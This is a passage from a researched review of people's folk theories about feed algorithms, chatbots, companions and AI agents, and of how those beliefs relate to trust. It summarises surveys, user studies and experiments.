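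Liu and colleagues also surveyed 300 American adults who used YouTube, and 44% did not know that the "Not interested" button existed. Those who knew of it thought it less effective than "Don't recommend channel", the opposite of what the audit found. But they may have been right about their own experience. In a 2022 field test for Mozilla, Ricks and McCrosky gave volunteers a browser button that secretly pressed one of YouTube's buttons, and "Don't recommend channel" did the most to prevent similar recommendations. The better button may depend on what a person wants to remove, since Mozilla's volunteers rejected whatever they disliked, while the audit's simulated users rejected a whole topic.

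### When people can predict an algorithm

Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026), in *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, argue that how well people predict an algorithm depends less on its complexity than on whether it follows an idea that people can find and apply. They propose three conditions, and claim that people predict an algorithm well only if it meets all of them.

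| Condition | Meaning | A ranking rule that fails it |
|---|---|---|
| Available | The idea comes easily to mind | Posts with the most odd digits in their like and reply counts |
| Compact | People can hold it as a single idea | Likes minus twenty times retweets, divided by views |
| Aligned | The software applies the idea as the person would | Likes, with random noise added |

Ranking by date meets all three conditions. So does ranking posts by toxicity. Although a complex neural network scores the posts, people can recognise toxicity themselves and mostly agree with the scores.

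To test the theory, the researchers assigned each of 1,250 Americans to one of 25 ranking algorithms. Participants looked at a feed of political posts that the algorithm had ranked, without being told the rule. They then guessed which of two new posts it would rank higher, first with feedback for practice and then without. Those whose algorithm met all three conditions guessed correctly 85% of the time, against 54% for everyone else, which is barely better than chance. Meeting only one or two of the conditions did not significantly improve accuracy. Even the hardest algorithm that met all three was easier to predict (79.6%) than the easiest that did not (61.6%).

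The alignment condition nearly assumes the result, since anyone who has found the right idea will, almost by definition, predict an aligned algorithm well. The more informative finding is that people who failed mostly did so because they hadn't found the idea. Participants who identified the rule completely predicted correctly 97.5% of the time. Among participants whose algorithm met all three conditions, 61% identified most or all of the rule, compared with fewer than 1% of the rest. The researchers themselves judged which algorithms met which conditions, and none of the feeds was personalised, so the figures may not carry over to TikTok.

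The conditions can help explain why one folk theory predicts a feed better than another. The personal engagement theory holds that a feed shows more of whatever its user interacts with. It is available, because people can see their own likes, and it is compact. It is also fairly well aligned, since the TikTok audit showed that watching a topic brings more of it. Users make mistakes where the alignment fails, on details such as how much a swipe counts compared with a button.

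The theory that a platform is shadowbanning someone for their politics comes to mind just as easily and is just as simple. Most creators have heard of shadowbans, and a drop in views is easy to notice. But a platform that demotes "borderline" or "sensitive" posts identifies them with its own classifiers, and creators cannot see the cutoff. The theory can therefore explain any post's poor performance afterwards, but it is little help in predicting which post will do poorly next.

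### Why false theories survive

A false theory can survive because the evidence against it is noisy. Suppose many creators start adding a useless hashtag, and each post has an even chance of getting more views than usual. About one creator in eight will see their first three posts with the hashtag do better than usual. Those creators may tell others that it works, while the rest quietly drop it.

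A false theory may also predict well because it tracks something related to the real rule. One participant in a study by Popowski and colleagues guessed that the shorter post would rank higher and was right 87% of the time, although the algorithm ranked posts by a formula of likes, retweets and views. Like Kempton's homeowners who held the valve theory, this person had little reason to look for a better theory.

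When a theory fails, people often keep it and add another. More than 50 participants described adding factors to their explanation after guessing wrong in practice. One started with the time of posting, added likes and replies, and then wondered about politics. Most did not work out how the factors combined, so almost any ranking would fit. Popowski and colleagues suggest that users hold several theories at once because they can always pick one that explains what just happened. Such a collection is hard to disprove and hard to use for prediction.

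People may also be satisfied with controls that don't work. In *The Illusion of Control* (2018), Vaccaro and colleagues built an experimental feed in which some settings worked and others changed the feed at random. People were more satisfied with the feed when it had settings, whether or not the settings worked, which the researchers compared to a placebo effect. When the feed did not behave as expected, participants often blamed themselves rather than the settings, which helped them keep believing the settings worked.

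Users' satisfaction with a control is therefore weak evidence of whether it works. YouTube's "Not interested" button removed most videos on an unwanted topic from the homepage, yet users who had tried it rated it only 3.42 out of 5.

### Mechanism and purpose

A user can be wrong about how a system works and still be right about what the company wants. People who think their phones listen to them are probably wrong about the microphone, but right that companies collect personal data to sell adverts.

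TikTok users who believed that an algorithm filtered people out because of their body size are a similar case. The leaked documents show that TikTok once wanted to keep some people out of the feed because of how they looked, including people with an "abnormal body shape". But the documents were instructions to human moderators, so they do not show that the algorithm did the filtering.

The Republicans who accused Twitter of political bias in 2018 were right that its search bar no longer suggested certain names, but they may have been wrong about the motive, since the evidence for a political purpose is weak. Twitter said the fault affected hundreds of thousands of accounts across the political spectrum. Huszár and colleagues (2022) later compared users who had an algorithmic feed with a randomly chosen group who did not, and found that Twitter's algorithm amplified right-leaning content in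 six of the seven countries studied.

Users' beliefs about an algorithm's purpose are often less likely to be wrong than their beliefs about its mechanism, partly because they are vaguer. "The platform shows people what it wants them to see" is true of almost any feed and rules out almost nothing. Even a more specific belief about purpose may not tell a user what to do. Someone may be right that TikTok wants to keep them watching, and still swipe past every unwanted video without knowing that the app has a button that usually works better.

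## What do people think chatbots and AI agents are doing?

Folk theories about feeds mostly explain why one post appears and another doesn't. A chatbot writes its own sentences and an AI agent also takes actions, so people need some idea of where the words come from and who decided on the actions.

### What surveys have found

In August 2025 the Searchlight Institute, an American think tank, and the polling firm Tavern Research surveyed 2,301 US adults. The education scholar Punya Mishra analysed their full published data in *How do people think AI works?* (2026). When the pollsters asked what a chatbot does in response to a prompt, 45% said it looks up the exact answer in a database. Another 28% said it guesses what words should come next, 21% that it follows a script of prewritten responses, and 6% that a person in the background writes each answer.

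Regular users of AI did no better, with 44% choosing the database and 27% choosing guessing. Eslami and colleagues found that people did not learn about Facebook's filter just by looking at its output. The same seems to be true of AI, since an answer looks the same whether the software retrieved or composed it.

The pollsters also asked how AI learns to write. Only 39% knew that it learns from huge amounts of text, while 33% thought programmers wrote rules for it and 23% thought people typed in answers to millions of questions. Frequent users and college graduates did do better on this question. When asked what it means for AI to "hallucinate", 51% knew that it means making things up, and 21% thought it means that the AI creates images in its mind.

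Two months later, from 7 to 16 October 2025, researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison surveyed 2,519 US adults. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) reports that 41.5% agreed at least somewhat that generative AI systems "can only do what humans tell them to do". A third disagreed, and a quarter took neither side. The questionnaire had described some AI technologies as able to work without human supervision, so this belief seems fairly sturdy.

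In the Wisconsin sample, 48.8% agreed at least somewhat that generative AI systems can produce reliable content, and about a quarter disagreed. But only 25.6% thought that generative AI can distinguish true from false, and 74.4% agreed that even a definitive answer might be wrong. Fewer than one in ten thought that an AI connected to the internet never makes things up.

Mishra suggests from the Searchlight data that people who think a chatbot looks up verified facts are likely to trust it too much. That is an inference, because the survey did not test whether the people who chose the database answer also trusted chatbots more. The Wisconsin figures give some reason to doubt it. If both samples represent the same public, 45% of adults believe chatbots use a database and 74.4% know that a definitive answer may be wrong, so at least 19% must hold both beliefs. The two beliefs are compatible,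 since databases contain mistakes too.

Both surveys offered people ready-made statements, and some respondents may have picked "database" because it was the most familiar word on the list. Pew Research Center let people answer in their own words. For *What do Americans think AI is?*, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) asked 5,119 US adults, from 17 to 23 February 2026, what technology first came to mind when they thought of AI. About three in ten mentioned chatbots, 8% mentioned robots or science fiction such as *The Terminator*, and only 3% mentioned search engines. This does not conflict with the Searchlight result, because Pew asked what people associate with AI, not how they think it works. Many people seem to think that a chatbot works like a search engine without thinking of search engines as AI.

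### What a chatbot does

A chatbot is built around a language model, a program that takes in text and calculates how likely each possible next word is. Lin (2026) describes how it works in *Six misconceptions about large language models*. Developers first train the model on an enormous amount of text, adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, until it predicts the text well. They then train it further on example answers and on people's ratings of its answers. After that, the weights stay fixed while people use the chatbot. To write a reply, the software picks a next word using the model's probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats.

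Suppose someone asks a chatbot for the capital of Australia, and the model gives "Canberra" a probability of 95% and "Sydney" 4%. If the software always picks the most likely word, it will output Canberra every time, but if it picks at random in proportion to the probabilities, it will output Sydney about once in 25 tries. A database returns nothing when it has no entry for a question, but a model can always generate a next word, so a chatbot can give a fluent answer to a question it has no good information about.

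In many chatbots, the software around the model can search the web and add the text of the pages it finds to the model's input before the model answers. The model can also write commands, such as one to run a calculation or open a web page. The software carries out each command and gives the model the result. An AI agent repeats this loop many times.

Most of the beliefs in the surveys are therefore partly right.

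| Belief | What is right about it | What is wrong or missing |
|---|---|---|
| It looks up the exact answer in a database | Many chatbots search the web or stored files | The model still composes the answer, and may misreport what the search found |
| It follows a script | Companies write standing instructions for the chatbot, and filters block some replies | Nobody wrote the answers in advance |
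| People typed in answers to millions of questions | Developers do train models on example answers | The model learns patterns from them and does not hand them out |
| A person writes each answer | People wrote the training text and rated sample answers | Nobody is typing during the chat |
| It can only do what humans tell it to do | It needs a prompt or a timer to start | The model chooses the words, and in an agent it chooses the steps too |
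| It guesses what words should come next | This describes how the model writes | It leaves out searching and the use of tools |

The pollsters counted the last belief as correct, yet Lin includes it among the six misconceptions. Lin objects to the word "just", because people who call a chatbot "just autocomplete" treat a true statement about the model as a full account of the product. One system in Lin's review let a language model query a public collection of genetics databases, and it scored 0.83 on a test of genomics questions. Models without such tools scored between 0 and 0.44. Someone who thought the system only guessed words would have expected too little of it, while someone who believed the database theory would have been nearly right.

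Lin argues that researchers and policymakers also hold folk theories of language models, because a theory is "folk" if it explains things informally, regardless of the speaker's education.

### Do chatbots read their sources?

In interviews for *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI* (2026), participants also often assumed that a chatbot searches databases or rephrases online sources. How wrong they were depends on the product, because a chatbot does retrieve pages when its search tool is switched on.

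In *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI*, Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues (2026) watched 20 university students use Copilot, the assistant built into Microsoft's Edge browser, to research a cooking ingredient and plan a day out in a city. All the students had used other AI assistants but were new to Copilot. The most common belief was that it ran a web search and summarised the results, which is close to how it works, since it bases its answers on a Bing search. The interface had given them a clue by displaying messages such as "searching for vegetarian restaurants near Soho" while they waited. Like the white gaps in the FeedVis display of Facebook posts, these messages showed people a little of the mechanism.

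The students were less accurate about the details. They agreed that Copilot chose popular information, but "popular" meant Google's top results to one student, the most-clicked pages to another and the most often repeated claims to a third. Many also thought Copilot would give the same answer if asked the same question later, as long as the sources had not changed. Unlike a database, though, a chatbot may pick different words each time.

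They also disagreed about how to phrase a request. Some wrote long prompts because they thought these would produce more detailed answers, while others kept prompts short because they thought Copilot missed things in long ones. When an answer disappointed them, they often blamed their own wording, just as users of Vaccaro and colleagues' experimental feed blamed themselves when its settings had no effect.

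Their trust in citations was a more serious mistake. Most took a link as a sign that the answer was accurate, and did not open it. One student who did open a link had asked Copilot about the drawbacks of cooking with thyme. The link led to a health service website on how to talk to people in distress, where "thyme" was part of a mnemonic. The student was confused, but still thought the drawbacks Copilot listed were correct because they sounded logical.

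*Where Information Comes From*, a report by CNTI, an organisation that studies news and technology, draws on interviews with people in the United States and India who used chatbots at least weekly. Interviewees often said that a chatbot had "read" or "understood" the pages it linked to, and so assumed that its answer matched them. One Indian interviewee called chatbots "nothing but a library". An American saw no need to check the links, because "you can always double check if you want to". When interviewees did check an answer, they most often compared it with another chatbot's, which is a weak test if both chatbots draw on the same pages.

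Believing that a chatbot reads its sources is more dangerous than believing that it searches. Many chatbots do search, but someone who thinks a chatbot reads may expect it to notice whether a page is about herbs, as a human reader usually would.

### What a chatbot remembers

People's beliefs about memory vary even more. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory*, interviewed 18 people in China, aged 19 to 27, mainly about ChatGPT's memory feature. They found four views:

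- **It lasts for one chat.** Some thought the chatbot forgets everything when the user opens a new window.
- **It feeds the training.** Others thought the company adds their conversations to the model itself, where their information might reach other users.
- **It is a summary.** A third group, often with some technical background, thought the chatbot picks out important points and keeps them in a separate store.
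- **They did not know.** Many admitted this, including some who used chatbots often.

Lin's account helps sort out these views by separating three things that people call memory. The first is what the model learned in training, which is stored in its weights and does not change during a chat. The second is the current conversation, which is part of the text the model receives each time it replies. The model loses any of the conversation that drops out of that text. The third is the logs, profiles or notes that the company may keep outside the model, some of which it may insert into later chats.

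The first group was therefore describing a chatbot that keeps no outside notes. Some opened a new chat when the chatbot kept following a mistaken instruction, which often works because the new chat starts without the old text. The second group was wrong that a conversation changes the model as it happens, but a company may use logs of the conversation to train a later model. The third group came closest to how ChatGPT's memory works. One participant with a background in software engineering described a chatbot that analyses what the user says and stores selected points in a separate "memory".

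According to *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026), which draws on earlier research, most users hold the first view and assume that anything sensitive they disclose stays within a single chat. But ChatGPT's memory carries information about users from one chat to the next, and this can include their feelings as well as plain facts. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) gives the example of a stored entry that records a user's fear of failure in making major career decisions. Someone who opens a new chat to keep a health worry apart from their work may be wrong to assume that the two stay separate.

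The opposite mistake is to think that a chatbot remembers everything. Lin suggests that users ask where a particular product stores information and how it reuses it, rather than whether the model remembers them. The answer differs between products and can change with a setting, so no single theory of chatbot memory can be right for all of them.

### Companions that seem to wait

Some people use a chatbot, called an AI companion, as a friend or partner. Fabes, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Side of the Human-AI Companion Relationship*, argue that these users are often right that a companion adapts to them but wrong about how. The model computes only when some input reaches it, so it does not miss anyone between messages. A good-morning message comes from separate scheduling software, which prompts the model to write a greeting at a set time. The companion's name, age and life story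 are text in a file that someone could replace overnight.

Fabes and colleagues therefore distinguish how a long relationship changes the person from how it changes the companion. The person's nervous system changes, while the companion's model stays the same and only the editable files around it are added to. Users who notice the companion's new behaviour may assume it has changed as they have, and infer that it cares.

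People can make this mistake even when they set up the timers and files themselves. For *A Life of Its Own*, Feng, Xiao and Shen (2026) interviewed ten women who had built or modified their own companions, nine of whom described them as romantic partners. The women had written instructions, connected memory files or set timers to wake the model, and they understood what these parts did. They still experienced their companions as making choices of their own. A participant might say that the timer was hers, but that what the companion did when it woke up was its own decision.

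Feng and colleagues also examined the code of twelve open-source projects, and it supports the women's description. In these systems, the code creates an occasion to act, such as a timer that goes off while the user is away. The model then determines whether to revise its notes about the user, write about its own day or send a message. The women described a choice that the software does leave to the model, and it can be useful to ask what the companion is trying to do when it makes that choice. They would be mistaken only if they took its account of itself literally. A companion whose timer goes off at five o'clock may write that it spent the afternoon waiting, although the model did nothing until then.

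Users also learn little from conversation about which limits will hold. If someone tells a companion chatbot not to message them at work, some systems block the messages in code, while others only give the model an instruction that it might not follow. The chatbot could reply "of course" in either case. Feng and colleagues found that users typically added enforced limits only after something had gone wrong.

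All ten women came from one social media platform, where they had posted about their companions. Their cases show that a person can understand the technology and still sense that the companion is independent, but not how often this happens among companion users, most of whom have never seen the code.

### What agents do with an instruction

Agents test the belief that AI can only do what humans tell it to. In *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025), 31 people who had never used an AI agent tried OpenAI's Operator and a rival, Manus. Each person thought aloud while doing two tasks, such as planning a three-day holiday, making slides or deciding how to spend $2,000 on their own development.

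Some participants treated the agent as a machine that carries out one instruction at a time. They typed only the first step of the task, and the agent treated that step as the whole task. Others expected to supply the material for their slides and found that the agent did the research itself. One came to think of it "as if it were an administrative assistant". Participants formed these theories from what the agents did, because they saw few clues on the screen beforehand.

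The agents also made choices nobody had asked them to make. One participant complained that the agent planning a holiday never asked whether they wanted one bed or two, or a view of the pool. Another asked for slides about bats and got pictures with hardly any text. "It thinks I'm an expert at bats," the participant said. Both agents did what they were told in a narrow sense, but instructions leave many details open, and agents fill them in. People who believe that AI only follows orders will expect it to stop or ask when its instructions don't cover something.

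Users may also misread an agent that does stop. When Operator needed someone to sign in to Google Slides, it asked the user to "Take Over". One participant thought it wanted them to make the slides themselves, and protested, "I'm giving you a job, and you're throwing the job back at me". In 14 of the 31 sessions an agent hit at least one error, such as a website that blocked it as a suspected bot. Operator usually froze without an error message, and many people did not realise it had failed. They blamed the delay on an incompatible website, their computer's security settings or their own ignorance. Another participant wondered whether hiding the agent's progress reports would make it work faster.

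These were first encounters with early agents, lasting about 20 minutes per task, so regular users may correct such mistakes. The Searchlight results suggest that regular use alone may not be enough, though users get clearer feedback when an agent books the wrong hotel than when a chatbot writes a plausible paragraph.

### One AI or many?

People often apply their beliefs about one AI system to another. Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Companionship Develops*, surveyed 303 users of AI companions and then had 110 of them talk to a plain chatbot, Study Bot, once a week for four weeks. At first people saw Study Bot differently from their own companions, but their views of the two began to converge in the third week. How someone saw their own companion also strongly predicted how they saw Study Bot. Since everyone in the study already had a companion, people without one might have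 kept seeing Study Bot as a plain tool.

People also tend to expect an AI system that is good at one thing to be good at others. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) reports experiments in which people judged how well human and AI partners would answer questions on different topics. Both kinds of partner varied across topics by nearly the same amount, but participants expected the AI to be more consistent than the person, even after seeing evidence against it. The researchers call this a "general intelligence" bias. It concerns the abilities of one AI, and does not show that people regard separate AIs as a single mind.

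In two experiments reported in *The AI Double Standard* (2024), participants who read about an AI that did something harmful thought worse of other AIs as well. In the first experiment, the effect was about as large when the wrongdoer was human. In the second, with 684 people, the researchers gave the wrongdoer a name, and the effect persisted for AIs but not for humans. The researchers suggest that people see AIs as an outgroup whose members are much alike. But participants could have judged other AIs by one AI's behavior without thinking that all AIs share a mind.

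Judging one AI by another is also partly reasonable. Seymour and colleagues point out that a small number of models power a vast range of apps under different names. The Copilot that their students used ran on GPT-4, which OpenAI also offered in ChatGPT, so a weakness in one could easily turn up in the other. There is much less reason to judge a self-driving car by a chatbot.

The same students distinguished sharply between chatbots and feeds. They all called Copilot AI, but many were puzzled when an interviewer asked how Instagram might use AI to suggest cafés. They thought Instagram and TikTok had "algorithms" that learned about people from what they watched, while Copilot had only what someone typed into it. In fact, both kinds of system rely on machine learning and can infer things a user never stated. One student realised that asking Copilot for halal restaurants would let it infer their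 religion, but only after the interviewer brought up privacy.

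## Does a person's theory predict their trust?

Mishra suspected that people who think a chatbot looks up verified facts trust it too much. To test this, a researcher has to measure both the theory and the trust in the same people. Some researchers have done this with surveys. Others have run experiments that change what people believe about a system and test whether their trust changes too.

### Knowing less and wanting more

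Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025), in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, compared how much people know about AI with how willing they are to use it, which they call receptivity. They first asked four groups what they expected, and between 64% and 74% of each group predicted that people who know more about AI want to use it more. All 36 executives they surveyed at a large European insurance company said they would aim new AI products at customers who knew more about AI.

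The studies mostly found that people who knew less about AI were more inclined to use it. In one, 234 undergraduates took a 25-question test on AI, and those with lower scores were willing to use a chatbot more for four writing assignments, on a scale from not at all to handing in its text unchanged. The same pattern appeared among 401 online workers who reported how often they had used AI tools in the past six months, and in a representative sample of 1,006 Americans who said whether they would rather have an AI or a person do five tasks.

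Tully and colleagues attribute this to how people with little knowledge of AI understand it. Someone who does not know how software finds patterns may think that a program needs a sense of humour to predict which jokes are funny. In their surveys, people with lower scores were more likely to see AI as magical and feel awe at it, which partly explained their greater interest. This is a folk theory only in the loosest sense, like some Facebook users' belief that the site was all-seeing. But it can be tested, because AI should stop seeming magical for tasks that nobody thinks require human qualities, such as calculation. In the last study, people who knew less were keener on AI than people who knew more for tasks that seemed to need human qualities, but less keen on it for other tasks.

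People with lower scores also thought AI was less capable and feared its effects more, yet they wanted to use it more. So willingness to use AI is a poor stand-in for trust. Only one comparison, across 27 countries, included a question about trust itself. People in countries with less AI expertise were more likely to say that they trusted companies using AI as much as other companies. But this pattern across countries may not hold for the individuals within them.

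### What a correlation is worth

One way to judge the size of a correlation, written r, is to ask how often it would let someone guess right. Suppose a researcher measures how far people hold a certain theory and how much they trust a system, and splits the group at the median on both. For each person, the researcher looks only at the theory and guesses whether that person's trust is above or below the median. Guessing at random would be right 50% of the time. If both measures follow bell curves, the share of correct guesses is:

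share correct = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

The formula comes from geometry. If both scores are measured in standard deviations from the average, a person's trust score is r × B plus √(1 − r²) × E, where B is the theory score and E is everything unrelated to the theory. Plotted with B on one axis and E on the other, people form a round cloud. One line through the centre separates high from low theory scores, and another separates high from low trust scores. The guess is wrong for people in the two wedges where one score is high and the other is low. When r is 0, the lines cross at 90 degrees and these wedges hold half the cloud. When r is 0.3, the lines cross at about 72.5 degrees, so the wedges hold 72.5/180, or about 40%, of the cloud, and the guess is right for the other 60%.

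A correlation of 0.3, which is fairly typical of this research, raises the number of correct guesses in a hundred from 50 to 60. The table applies the formula to four of Tully and colleagues' studies, using correlations calculated from their published test statistics. The correlations are negative because people who knew less were more receptive, so the guess is that someone with a low score will be receptive.

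| People | What the researchers compared with AI knowledge | r | Correct guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 234 students | Willingness to use a chatbot for assignments | −0.23 | 57% |
| 401 online workers | Reported use of AI tools | −0.28 | 59% |
| 1,006 Americans | Preference for an AI over a person | −0.32 | 60% |
| 1,000 online participants | Readiness to adopt AI | −0.07 | 52% |

Theories are more informative about people with extreme views. If r is 0.3, someone two standard deviations above average on the theory has about a 74% chance of above-average trust, but few people are that extreme. A correlation of this size is more useful to a company or government estimating how the average response will differ between two large groups than to someone predicting how one user will feel.

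### Telling people what a chatbot wants

A correlation cannot show that the theory causes the trust. To test that, researchers have to give people different theories of the same system. Pataranutaporn, Liu and colleagues (2023) did this with a mental health support chatbot in *Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI can increase perceived trustworthiness*. MIT News' *Is AI in the eye of the beholder?* describes the design. The researchers told some of their 310 participants that the chatbot cared about their well-being, others that it would try to deceive them, and the rest that it had no motives. Everyone then talked to it for about half an hour to decide whether to recommend it to a friend. Half of each group talked to a chatbot based on the language model GPT-3, and the other half to a version of ELIZA, a simple rule-based program from the 1960s.

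Afterwards, participants rated how trustworthy the chatbot was from 1 to 7 and said what they thought its motives were. The table shows the average ratings, grouped first by what the researchers had told participants and then by what participants said they believed.

| | Caring | No motive | Manipulative |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, by what people were told | 5.13 | 4.59 | 3.81 |
| GPT-3, by what people believed | 5.17 | 4.37 | 2.38 |
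| ELIZA, by what people were told | 1.83 | 1.88 | 2.02 |
| ELIZA, by what people believed | 3.13 | 1.88 | 1.35 |

The top row is the best evidence that a theory can affect trust. Participants were randomly assigned to hear different stories about a GPT-3 chatbot, and those who heard that it was caring trusted it 1.3 points more than those who heard that it was manipulative, a difference of about 0.8 standard deviations. But people who heard that it was manipulative were about as willing to recommend it to a friend (3.83) as those who heard that it had no motives (3.89).

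The story made no difference to trust in ELIZA. Participants found ELIZA repetitive and often nonsensical, and a story about a kind motive did not make up for that. This is also some evidence that people were not just repeating what the researchers had told them, since their ratings of ELIZA should then have changed too.

Not everyone believed what they were told about the chatbot. According to MIT News, 88% of those told it was caring believed it, as did 79% of those told it had no motives, but only 44% of those told it was manipulative. People told the same thing could also form opposite opinions. Of two people told that the chatbot had no motives, one was "absolutely amazed by this AI" and the other called it a "worthless attempt at a trend".

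### A toddler or a trained professional

In *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration* (2020), Khadpe and colleagues varied what people believed about a system's ability, not its motives. Participants booked a trip by text chat with what they thought was a bot. Five customer-support workers typed the replies, without knowing how the researchers had described the bot. The researchers told some participants that it was modelled on a "toddler" or an "inexperienced teenager", and others a "trained professional travel assistant" or a "shrewd travel executive". A control group received no description.

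Before the chat, the 140 participants rated how usable they expected the bot to be on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 2.41 when the label implied low competence and 3.10 when it implied high competence. After the chat, the order reversed. People who had expected a toddler or a teenager rated the bot's usability at 4.02, against 3.58 for those who had expected an expert, and they were also more eager to keep using it (4.25 against 3.42). In a second study with five labels and about 20 people for each, the toddler label did best.

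A third study asked 80 new people which service they would try, without letting them use it. They were keener on the supposed experts (2.95) than on the supposed beginners (1.50). Believing that a service was a beginner therefore predicted reluctance before use and enthusiasm after it. Khadpe and colleagues think this is because people judge a system against what they expected, so they are impressed when a supposed toddler finds a suitable hotel and disappointed when a supposed professional cannot answer a question about the spa.

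This looks at odds with the mental health experiment, in which a flattering description of the chatbot raised trust and kept it higher through half an hour of use. The results probably differ because a travel booking shows fairly quickly whether the assistant is competent, while a conversation about stress shows much less about whether the chatbot means well. Beliefs about motives may therefore last longer, though neither team tested this. Khadpe and colleagues also had human workers operate their bot, so it was good enough to exceed low expectations. A label like "toddler" might not have helped a weaker bot such as ELIZA.

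### Does the story matter more than the system?

There seems to be no exact replication of the mental health experiment, but later studies have tested related ideas on newer chatbots. They suggest that how well a system performs affects trust more than what people hear about it.

Chen and colleagues made videos presenting language models as machines, tools or companions, and asked their first group of participants how much they trusted what language models produce. Trust was highest among people who watched the tool video (4.77 out of 7) and lowest among those who watched the companion video (4.31). The companion video had persuaded viewers that language models have richer mental lives, so people who see more mind in a system do not necessarily trust its answers more. Viewers of the machine and tool videos were also more confident than people who saw no video that they could get a language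 model to do what they wanted.

*The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models* (Colombatto, Birch and Fleming, 2025) examines whether people's beliefs about a language model's mind predict their trust in it. It separates the belief that a model has experiences, such as emotions or consciousness, from the belief that it is intelligent. According to *The Embodied Hijack*, the two beliefs predicted people's trust in the model's advice differently. A researcher who asked only whether someone thinks a chatbot "has a mind" would miss this difference.

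Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions*, varied the chatbot's behaviour, not its description. In more than 2,000 exchanges with 115 people, mostly young adults in Los Angeles, they instructed a chatbot to show different levels of warmth and competence, or of empathy. Warmth made it seem much more human, by up to 1.3 points out of 7, but competence did not. Competence mattered most for trust. Moving from the least to the most competent version raised trust by 2.3 points, while the same step in warmth raised it by 0.6. Expressing understanding of the user's feelings raised trust by about half a point, but claiming to share them had no effect.

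| What the researchers changed | Comparison | Difference in trust, out of 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Competence (Kadambi and colleagues) | Most v. least | 2.3 |
| Stated motive, GPT-3 (Pataranutaporn and colleagues) | Caring v. manipulative | 1.3 |
| Warmth (Kadambi and colleagues) | Most v. least | 0.6 |
| Video about language models (Chen and colleagues) | Tool v. companion | 0.5 |
| Stated motive, ELIZA (Pataranutaporn and colleagues) | Caring v. manipulative | No clear difference |

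These figures are only roughly comparable, because the questions and participants differed. Each of Kadambi and colleagues' participants also encountered several versions of the chatbot, and the contrast probably made the differences more noticeable. Still, competence, which users can see for themselves, has the largest effect in the table.

*Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability* (Banks and Li, 2026) is perhaps the closest successor to the mental health experiment. Before participants talked to an AI companion, they read a description of it as either having a mind or lacking one. Most were sceptical that it could be good company. Those told it had a mind were somewhat less sceptical that they could feel in step with it, but no less sceptical that it could help them grow as people. The study measured views of companionship rather than trust, but here too a description of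 the chatbot's mind had a limited effect.

### What explanations do to trust

If people trust a system less because they misunderstand it, explaining it should increase their trust. It sometimes does, depending on what they expected the system to do.

Kizilcec (2016), in *How Much Information?*, tested this in an online course where students marked each other's essays and an algorithm adjusted the marks for bias. According to the marketing research service WARC, 103 students took part. Some received only their mark, while others also received an explanation, in varying detail, of how the algorithm had arrived at it. Students whose mark was lower than they expected trusted the algorithm less, unless they had received an explanation, but too much information reduced their trust again. The explanation did not affect trust among students who got about the mark they expected.

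For *I had a solid theory before but it's falling apart*, Springer and Whittaker (2018) built the E-meter, a program that reads what a person writes about an emotional experience and shows on a dial how positive or negative the writing is. Some people saw only the dial, while others also saw the program highlight each word it counted, in green for positive and in orange or red for negative.

Some people who saw only the dial guessed that it measured typing speed or text length. The highlighting often cleared this up. One student had called the dial untrustworthy. After seeing the highlighted words, the student worked out that "my best friend getting arrested" had scored too well because of the words "best friend", and then made excuses for the dial's mistake.

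The highlighting had the opposite effect on another student, who had assumed that the program labelled words as positive or negative and worked out the ratio. After seeing the highlighted words, the student said, "I had a solid theory before, but it's falling apart." The theory was nearly right, since the program gave weights to 600 words and added them up. The highlighting showed how often a method like that goes wrong. For example, one person in the follow-up study had written "I was not thrilled", and the program scored "thrilled" as very positive.

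That follow-up had 41 participants. Springer and Whittaker asked each person how positive their own writing was and how positive the E-meter had judged it to be, and used the gap between the two answers as the measure of expectation violation. Their analysis gives these estimates of how accurate people thought the program was:

- Dial only: accuracy rating = 7.0 − 1.7 × gap
- Dial and highlighted words: accuracy rating = 5.6 − 0.7 × gap

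When the gap is zero, people who saw the highlighting rated the program 1.4 points lower than people who did not. When the gap is three points, they rated it about 1.8 points higher. The two groups' ratings are equal at a gap of about 1.3. Highlighting therefore reassured people who thought the program had misread them and unsettled people who had been content with it.

Kizilcec found no such harm among students who got the mark they expected. This may be because the explanations in that study described a marking procedure, while the highlighting pointed out particular mistakes. The E-meter study is also small. Among people who saw only the dial, the gap and the accuracy rating had a correlation of −0.90, which is unsurprising because someone who thinks the program misread their mood has more or less already said that it is inaccurate.

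In *Progressive Disclosure* (2018), Springer and Whittaker had 100 people try both versions. Participants at first expected the version with highlighting to perform better, but changed their minds after using it. Springer and Whittaker suggest that designers start with simple feedback that hides possible errors while users form a working theory. That might well protect trust, but the E-meter was off by about 16 points out of 100 on average, and the people who lost confidence in it had seen real errors. Hiding those errors to keep their trust would help the designer more than the user.

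### Does the trust come first?

In most of these studies, people reported their theory and their trust at about the same time. Someone who has a pleasant conversation with a chatbot may decide both that it is trustworthy and that it cares, without either belief causing the other. Or they may trust it first and then adopt a flattering theory to explain why.

What the researchers told people about ELIZA had no effect on trust, but what people believed about its motives afterwards was closely related to trust, which was 1.35 among those who thought it manipulative and 3.13 among those who thought it caring. Something other than the researchers' story must have produced most of that link. With GPT-3, the gap in trust between caring and manipulative was about twice as large when Pataranutaporn and colleagues grouped people by what they believed (2.8 points) as when they grouped them by what they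 had been told (1.3). A survey that asked people about their beliefs without first telling them anything about the AI would have shown only the larger gap, and researchers might have attributed all of it to those beliefs.

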